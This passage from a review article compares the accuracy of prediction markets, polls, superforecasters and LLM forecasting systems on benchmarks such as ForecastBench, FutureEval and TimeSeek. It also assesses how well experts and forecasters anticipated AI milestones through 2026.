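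With only two of the ten superforecaster teams, about 26 people, the simple average scored 0.176, still well ahead of the ordinary crowd.

The comparison between markets and polls is weaker for superforecasters than for ordinary participants because the researchers did not assign superforecasters at random. Those who had held the title longest could choose, and 85 of 107 chose the polls. The researchers also extremized the poll forecasts but not the market prices. When they extremized the prices afterwards, using a parameter value that had worked in the previous season, the superforecaster market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the best poll's.

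Other work also supports selecting the best forecasters but differs on how much it helps. Robin Hanson, an economist who pioneered prediction markets, wrote in *Wanted*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that most of the value in his team's forecasting system came from a few dozen of its thousands of participants. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis of Metaculus forecasts, cites a 2014 study of 90 data sets in which select crowds did only slightly better than full ones. The Good Judgment Project could select unusually well because it had thousands of people and several seasons of scores.

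Market results can also help identify good forecasters. Traders who earned the superforecaster title in a market later did as well in polling teams as people who had earned it in polls. Among ordinary participants, rankings were more stable from one season to the next in the polls (a correlation of 0.38) than in the markets (0.20), perhaps because one large bet can decide a trader's earnings for the season.

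### Does the type of market matter?

The fourth-season markets used an automated market maker instead of an order book. This program always quoted a price and raised it as people bought, so traders didn't have to wait for another person to take the other side. Each share paid $100 if the event happened. At the project's settings, buying 100 shares in a new market raised the price from $50 to $59.87.

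The project had tested this design in its third season by randomly assigning more than 1,300 people to one of the two market types. Over 147 questions, the automated market maker scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245. The two were nearly equal on busy questions, and the order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life. Atanasov and colleagues think the difference between the designs explains why the polls beat the market in the 2017 study but only tied with it in the fourth season.

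Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, the design that performed worse. That weakness may not apply to their largest contracts, which attract far more traders than the project's 80 or so per question. It is more likely to apply to their contracts with few traders.

### Intelligence analysts, pollsters and economists

Penn Today reports that superforecasters beat the US intelligence community by about 30%, a figure often cited as proof that skilled amateurs beat experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced the figure to a study that instead compared a prediction market among intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, with the Good Judgment Project's best method for pooling forecasts, which used ordinary volunteers' answers as well as superforecasters'. When the project's volunteers traded in their own market,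 they did only about as well as the analysts, so much of the 30% seems to come from the pooling formula.

The review found surprisingly few other studies that compare skilled forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, which is unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

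It is also unclear whether the analysts' market did better than the reports that analysts normally write. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) argues that analysts who join a market may be the ones who like numerical forecasting and are good at it. The reports gave no exact probabilities, so other people had to read them and supply the numbers. The reports' average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader, according to technicalities and colleagues. That range is too wide to show whether the market did better.

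Markets have a better record against opinion polls. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, corrected both for known biases and compared their state-by-state forecasts of the 2008 US presidential and Senate races. The markets were more accurate early in the campaign and in uncertain races. Vaughan Williams and Reade (2015), in *Forecasting Elections*, studied many US elections and found that markets gave more precise forecasts than polls, experts or a statistical model, and improved as the vote approached. Beating polls is easier than it sounds, because traders can read the polls and add whatever else they know.

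Markets' advantage can also be small. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010) found that betting markets were only slightly more accurate than polls of fans on thousands of American football games. Simple statistical models with two or three inputs came close to both.

Asterisk points out that on interest rates, inflation and unemployment, Kalshi and Polymarket largely repeat what futures prices and surveys of economists show, though they update faster. A trader who copies the economists' consensus will be about as accurate as the economists, so matching their accuracy is not evidence that trading adds anything.

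### The current exchanges

There appears to be no randomized study of Kalshi or Polymarket like the one from 2017. The closest recent comparison is Chris Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, which covers 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. It scored Polymarket's prices and a panel of professional superforecasters on whether the bank would raise, hold or cut its interest rate, for each day on which both had a forecast. The superforecasters did better on 76% of the days. When scores were averaged by meeting, so that long-running questions did not dominate, the superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket scored 0.126 (lower is better).

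Karvetski works for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, and chose a subject in which its forecasters already had a strong record. Twenty-five meetings is also a small sample, especially because the four banks often respond to the same economic news. Still, central-bank decisions should suit a prediction market because they are frequent and well publicized and have clear outcomes.

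ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, includes questions from prediction markets. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint, reports that superforecasters added substantial information beyond the price in the one ForecastBench round with published human forecasts. That agrees with the Good Judgment Project's third season, but a single round is weak evidence.

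An Asterisk article tried to compare the two exchanges with Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money market, but found too few shared questions. Its author, who used to work at Metaculus and now runs an AI forecasting company, concluded that even if heavily traded markets are more accurate than earlier methods, their operators haven't shown it.

### Is the market price the best standard?

In the experiments, most of the differences in accuracy came from who made the forecasts. Using recent forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with better track records mattered next most, and extremizing (pushing the combined probability closer to 0 or 1) helped a little. Market trading can achieve the same things, but a poll can do as well.

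The effect of real money on accuracy is less clear, because none of the project's markets used it. The review by technicalities and colleagues lists three studies that compared real-money with play-money markets. Two found no clear difference on American football and soccer. The third found that real-money markets were more accurate on questions outside sport, which are more relevant to forecasts of AI milestones. Money might also attract professionals who would not volunteer for a tournament.

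Li and colleagues cite the 2017 experiment as evidence that markets "often match or beat polls on identical questions", and use this to support prices as a benchmark for LLMs. This is true of simple averages, but they omit the finding that team polls beat the markets once the researchers pooled them properly.

Treating the market price as the highest standard can therefore make a forecaster look better than it is. Someone who scored 0.19 on the project's fourth-season questions would have beaten the ordinary market comfortably but lost to every combination of superforecasters in the table. A forecast that is less accurate than the price may also still contain information that would improve the price when the two are averaged.

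A market price has a large practical advantage because it already exists. To build a superforecaster panel, organizers must first find skilled people, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise those with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters. The panel must then answer each new question and update its answers. On questions that no panel has answered, a price from an active market is probably the best human forecast available, and a reasonable minimum for another forecaster to beat.

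## How do LLM forecasts compare with market prices and human forecasters?

On ordinary questions about politics, economics and sport, the best LLM systems now forecast about as well as groups of skilled people, but few have clearly beaten market prices. These results depend heavily on when the model made its forecast, whether its prompt included the market price, and how many questions have resolved. A model given the price can score fairly well by repeating it, and a model tested on past events may have had access to the outcome.

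### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts 500 new questions to LLMs every two weeks, before anyone knows the answers. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from statistical series. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its average for the previous year. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date.

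ForecastBench has a baseline leaderboard, where models work without tools or market prices, and a tournament leaderboard, where developers may use any tools and the prompt for a market question includes a price that is usually ten days old. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) found that ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. On the index used, a constant 50% forecast scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

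ForecastBench's human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters who answered a set of questions once, on 21 July 2024, with access to the market prices. Newer models have answered none of the same questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each score for question difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from other forecasters' scores, so the 2024 superforecasters can be compared with a 2026 model through the models tested in between.

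*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) compared LLM forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. The superforecasters' median forecast beat the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. GPT-4.5 achieved its score largely by copying the prices in its prompts on market questions. Members of the public had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd. The researchers extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026.

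Outside developers then began to enter their own systems. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that by January 2026 two of these systems had tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One was a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, which searched the web and averaged eight of its own forecasts. The other, from the AI forecasting company Cassi, wrote sub-questions, retrieved recent news and combined forecasts from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. If the result was far from the market price, another LLM reviewed it, and this step improved the score by almost 0.01.

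In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and four leading AI systems (p = 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind). Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

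A high p-value means the data don't show which of two forecasters is better, not that the two are equally good. The institute warned that its confidence intervals overlap a lot and that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, objected a week later in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a single snapshot of human forecasters from 2024. It added that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers often. It also considered some "market" questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, to really be dataset questions.

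The snapshot probably understates what superforecasters could do in 2026, when they could update their answers and use LLMs for research. The objection that forecasters worked alone is weaker, because ForecastBench uses the median of 39 people, and about 26 were enough for a strong average in the Good Judgment Project.

The larger problem is that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, against 521 of their dataset questions, yet each type counts for half of the overall score. Dominus calculates that on those 57 questions the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market price on the due date scored 0.100. The 95% interval for that 0.017 advantage runs from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's system had an advantage of 0.022 over the price on its own questions, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. This evidence is not enough to rank the superforecasters against Cassi's system.

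Most systems on the leaderboard did worse than the market. Of 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompts, which puts the entries at a slight disadvantage, but three-quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard also failed to beat the older price. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no entry demonstrably beat the market, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

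Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI system did about as well as the market and cited market trackers as a main input in its written explanations. Superforecasters did better. For example, they gave a September 2025 cut a 100% chance while the market stood in the low 90s. That call improved their Brier score by less than 0.01, and the sample is small because the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, which would add a current human baseline to the comparison.

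### Metaculus's professionals against bots

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, developers enter bots, programs that use one or more LLMs to research and answer questions. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions at the same time, and Metaculus hides their answers from the bots. The bots can search the web, so some may have found market prices on similar questions. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions only bots answered, then compares their combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts on the questions both groups answered.

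The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for instance 61% instead of 50%.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
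| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress for a year and then nearly closed the gap with the professionals. Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions that both groups answered, which opened between January and April and resolved by May. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions and led on numerical ones, though there were only 21 of those.

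*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result. A lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to giving the true outcome a probability of 50.1% instead of 50%. The two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about three points, so the data would also fit a real lead of six points for either side. The professionals still did better as individuals, with four of the ten beating every bot, compared with nine of ten in the spring.

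Better models explain part of the bots' progress, but the software around them matters too. Metaculus runs its own bots, which give different LLMs the same simple prompt and a summary of the news. In the spring, for the first time, none of these bots reached the top ten. The best of them used GPT-5.1. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research services in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, according to its developer. Metaculus does not claim that any particular feature caused the win.

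In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says he thinks LLMs are now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had argued that they could not compete. He notes that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's open summer tournament in August 2026, but he compares such results to exhibition matches. FutureEval is stronger evidence because everyone in the comparison answered the same questions, although those questions all resolved within months.

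### Models against market prices

Five studies tested LLMs on questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, but only some of them compared the forecasts with prices. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) followed contracts over their lifetimes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced the KalshiBench test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced a live test, Prophet Arena, and *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let models trade with real money. In Li and colleagues' study of Polymarket questions, the Claude models did only slightly better than a constant forecast.

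| Study | Models | Had the price? | When they forecast | What resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Ten, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | No | For five dates in each contract's life, after the fact | 150 Kalshi contracts |
| Nel | Five, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | No | Once, without web search | 300 Kalshi questions |
| Li and colleagues | Four Claude models, two Qwen models | No | Once, without web search | 3,000 Polymarket questions |
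| Yang and colleagues | Leading models of 2025 | Yes | Live, at several times before the event | 1,367 events with 72,136 contracts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 | Yes | Live, every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days | 700 positions |

TimeSeek gives the most direct comparison with prices. Its 150 contracts were spread evenly over politics, sport, economics, finance, and science and technology, and each had at least $5,000 in trades. Each model forecast as of the contract's opening, its close, and three dates in between, with and without a web search limited to pages older than the forecast date. Lee and colleagues scored each model against the price on the same date, so a positive skill score means the model did better than the price. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.167 just after opening, +0.059 a quarter of the way through, −0.136 at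 the halfway point and −0.829 just before closing. Four of the ten models beat the price at the start, and none did at the halfway point or later. Over all five dates, every model did worse than the price. Claude was closest at −0.068, meaning its Brier score was about 7% worse.

Skill scores calculated just before a market closes make the model's forecasts look worse than they are. By then the price is close to the outcome and its Brier score is small, so a modest error by the model produces a very negative skill score. If the price has a Brier score of 0.03 and the model has 0.055, the model's skill score is −0.83, although its forecasts may still be usable.

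Models did best on contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, where Claude's skill was +0.301 and seven of ten models beat the price. On contracts below 10 or above 90 cents, every model did much worse than the price. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points, it was on the right side 81% of the time in the 40–60 cent group and 20% of the time in the below-10 or above-90 group. The 40–60 cent group contains only 129 forecasts per model, some of them about the same contract on different dates, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Half the contracts in the study drew less than $35,000 in total trades, so some of the early prices may reflect very few trades and be easy to beat.

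Results also varied by subject. Claude beat the market price in sport and economics, but no model beat it in politics, finance, or science and technology. Web search helped all ten models overall, but it made six of them worse in science and technology.

Nel's KalshiBench compares models with the base rate instead of the market price. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 (lower is better), slightly better than the 0.240 from always forecasting 40%. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, and Nel concluded that they were severely overconfident.

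A confusing prompt probably explains much of this. It asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" and adds "90" may mean that it is 90% sure of "no". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 on only one of the 300 questions. If those numbers had been probabilities of "yes", it would have expected "yes" almost every time and been right on about 40% of questions, but its answers were right on 65%. KalshiBench is therefore poor evidence about how well these models forecast.

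Yang and colleagues reported small calibration errors in Prophet Arena, where models received the latest price and trading volume along with a common set of news items. These small errors are limited evidence of the models' own skill, because the price is already a fairly well-calibrated forecast. Events also averaged about 53 contracts each, which makes a low Brier score easy to get. More importantly, the models responded to new information more slowly than the market as events approached, which is consistent with TimeSeek's results.

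Most of the models in these five studies came out in 2025 or early 2026, but the two Qwen models date from September 2024. FutureEval's results suggest that systems have improved a good deal since some of these models came out, though mainly relative to people. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* covers 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026 and finds that the information models add to the market price has stayed near zero, even as the models grew. The paper tested individual models, so its finding may not apply to systems like Cassi's.

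### Trading losses and reported profits

Zhang and colleagues gave each of six models $10,000 to trade on Kalshi without human help from 12 January to 9 March 2026. GLM-4.7 lost 16.0%, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.2 about 20%, Claude Opus 4.5 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast more than 30%. For the last four weeks the models could also trade on Polymarket, where the average loss was 1.1% and one model made no trades. They could choose among all of Polymarket's contracts but only 29 series on Kalshi.

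These losses are weak evidence of poor forecasting. The models had to take the prices on offer, and Bürgi and colleagues found that takers on Kalshi lost about 31% on the average contract. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best forecasts in TimeSeek but lost more here than three other models. It also made the most trades (886). A trader who is right about the probability can still lose money by paying the spread too often or staking too much on one event.

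Two months of trading is also a short record. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February and down 20% a month later. Four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, traded with simulated money for three days. Their results ranged from a 10% loss to a 6% gain, but three days is too short a period to interpret them.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, relays the claim that a trader using AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If nobody added more money, the chance of doing this in a fair game before going broke is at most one in 57,000, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for an account chosen in advance. Luck is a more plausible explanation for the most successful of a very large number of accounts, and people rarely talk about the others.

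The claims come from founders of AI forecasting companies describing their own results. Checking them would require a full list of trades, deposits and withdrawals, including those from failed accounts. Even real profits could come from posting offers on both sides of the market or reacting quickly to news, neither of which requires week-ahead forecasts more accurate than the market price. Prediction Arena's losses are much better documented, but they came from general-purpose LLMs with basic tools, so they do not rule out profits from specialized systems.

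### Information leakage

New questions take months to resolve, so many researchers test models on questions that have already resolved. This risks leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid leakage by collecting forecasts before the events.

One way answers can leak to a model is through its training data. A model trained on data through August may recall the answer to a question that resolved in July instead of forecasting it. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by separating questions that resolved by the end of 2024 from those that resolved after the end of June 2025. But they list a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it could have seen the answers to many of the later questions. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, since it scored about the same as the other Claude models.

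Outcomes can also leak through web search. A news site may update an old article after the event but keep its original date, or a search engine may record the wrong date. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that its system matched superforecasters, eight months before the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity. A Metaculus review from May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026*, notes that the comparison used two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. The system's developers estimated that 1.65% of search results contained leaked information.

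Even that small share could matter, because a system may read many pages for each question. With 20 results per question and leaks scattered at random, about 28% of questions would have at least one leaked page. Most of those pages might reveal little, but learning the outcomes of only 3% of the questions would be enough to improve a score from 0.111 to 0.108. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, but acknowledged that it was too small to distinguish their system's accuracy from the market's.

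Leakage favors the model, but comparing its forecast with a contract's closing price favors the market. Suppose a contract pays out if a central bank cuts rates by 30 April, and an LLM without web search has training data that end in January. The closing price reflects three more months of inflation reports and speeches, so the model would lose to it even if it used its information perfectly. A fair comparison uses the market price on the date the model's information ends.

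Even a short delay between recording a market price and collecting forecasts affects how they compare. For 3,175 resolved questions on ForecastBench, Dominus found that the price shown to forecasters had a Brier score of 0.084, while the price ten days later, when the forecasts were due, scored 0.077. The difference is almost half the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters in January 2026.

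The mismatch can also favor the models, which may affect TimeSeek's most encouraging result. Lee and colleagues kept contracts that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among their models. But one contract ran for 337 days and closed by January 2026, so it must have opened by about the end of February 2025. A model with training data up to the fall of 2025 could know about months of events that the opening price could not reflect, even if it did not know the final outcome. GPT-5.2 did better at the opening date without web search (+0.125) than with it (+0.085), as one would expect if some of its advantage came from its training data. Lee and colleagues do not test this, and shorter contracts would be less affected, but their results for early forecasts may overstate how well models would do against the market on a new contract.

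### Does averaging several LLMs help?

Averaging helps most when forecasters make different mistakes. If several models have errors of the same size and any two models' errors have correlation r, the average of k models has a mean squared error equal to this fraction of a single model's:

r + (1 − r) / k

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging two models' forecasts reduces the error to 80% of its original size, and averaging five reduces it to 68%. Adding more models can't bring it below 60%. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging five would reduce it to 36%.

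LLMs learn from much of the same text and seem to share many errors. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between models' squared errors on the later questions, up from 0.42 on questions that resolved before 2025. Claude models accounted for most of the rise, since they gave similar, cautious forecasts about events they had not read about. Some of this correlation does not come from shared mistakes. If five good forecasters all give 20% to an event that then happens, they all score badly, even though no better forecast may have been possible.

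Combining a few good models has helped a little. In TimeSeek, the best pair, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, had a skill score of −0.041 against the market price, compared with −0.068 for Claude alone, but no pair beat the market overall. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Most of the individual bots already combined several runs or models. The developer of the best open-source bot, which finished 11th, included Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models.

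Adding more bots to the combined forecast eventually made it worse. In the spring, teams of 30 or more bots did clearly worse than the top ten. Wilson reports that in the summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Weak bots pull the median away from the better forecasts.

A market price may improve an LLM's forecast more than another LLM would. In TimeSeek, the correlation between a model's errors and the price's errors was only 0.19 to 0.41. Consistent with this, Cassi gained almost 0.01 by reviewing its forecasts against the price, although the resulting forecasts are no longer independent of the market.

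## How well have people and models predicted AI milestones?

Most of the questions in those tests were about politics, economics or sport. Far fewer forecasts about AI have been scored, and they have been less accurate. Forecasters with excellent records on elections and wars have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, sometimes by a wide margin, although some less carefully selected groups predicted benchmark scores fairly accurately.

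### The early tournaments

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament of 111 questions on AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, but only because opposite errors roughly canceled out. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

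The crowd's forecasts were also not very accurate. In this tournament, the crowd averaged 0.70 on the log score that Metaculus uses for numerical questions, against 2.17 for all such questions on the site. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range scores 0. The crowd did no better on questions with shorter horizons or more forecasters. Prieto warned that some questions had little to do with AI, since many of the supercomputers in the computing-power questions run scientific simulations and paper counts may follow conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about forecasting at the current pace of AI progress.

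The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader tournament from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to four things AI went on to achieve:

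| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' log scores would average −2.6 and the experts' −1.6. Someone who said 50% each time would have scored −0.7.

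Superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about some technologies. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, when the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The program had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

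### Good on benchmarks, half the true revenue

A later group did much better on AI benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting values below include OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was new and raised several scores:

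| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
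| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts were almost exact, and the SWE-bench forecast was too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the outcome stood at 66.3%, but a later correction raised the outcome to 72.6%, so the forecast missed by nearly 13 points. The RE-Bench outcome is also somewhat uncertain because it comes from testing one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

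On Cybench, some respondents thought the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate its past trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. For revenue, respondents started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. This explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far short of the actual revenue.

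Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

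These respondents were an atypical group, mostly early in their AI careers, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They may have predicted benchmark results well because they expected fast progress, but those who expected such machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

### The expert panel and the surprises of 2026

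Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions about AI every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they chose 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited scientists, economists, and staff of AI companies and policy groups. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

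In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI scored 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, experts, company leaders and himself with what happened. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* report the institute's early results from later surveys.

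| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts 75%, public 50%, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
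| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. When it opened, the record on the software tasks was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR, which runs the test, published a result for Anthropic's Mythos model that covered most of the progress the median panelist expected by December.

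Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel but still underestimated progress. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026. His forecast of six hours for the software tasks looked on track in October. Of the five formal forecasts he counted, three were within his range and two were much too low.

Of the groups Todd compared, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked well. He devised this rule after seeing the outcomes, so it needs testing on new forecasts. He also ranks *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts, because its own authors estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.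 But it put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's progress in forecasting, too. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute announced likely parity that July, but the survey question is still open because it requires AI to beat the superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many who gave early dates thought the benchmark's design would produce an early win that meant little.

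Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the site's summer 2026 open tournament. By 20 August, the highest-scoring bot de Neufville mentioned had 661 points, against 621 for the best human.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems as the most important unsolved questions in the field, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind by about 2054. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance below 30%, and another quarter gave one above 81%.

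Metaculus had two questions about AI solving open mathematical problems. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) had a forecast of 38% in November 2025. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work without human help and a journal to publish the result. In June 2026, its median forecast was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters.

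*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. In September, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. One such surprise would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits the pattern of the other misses. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off".

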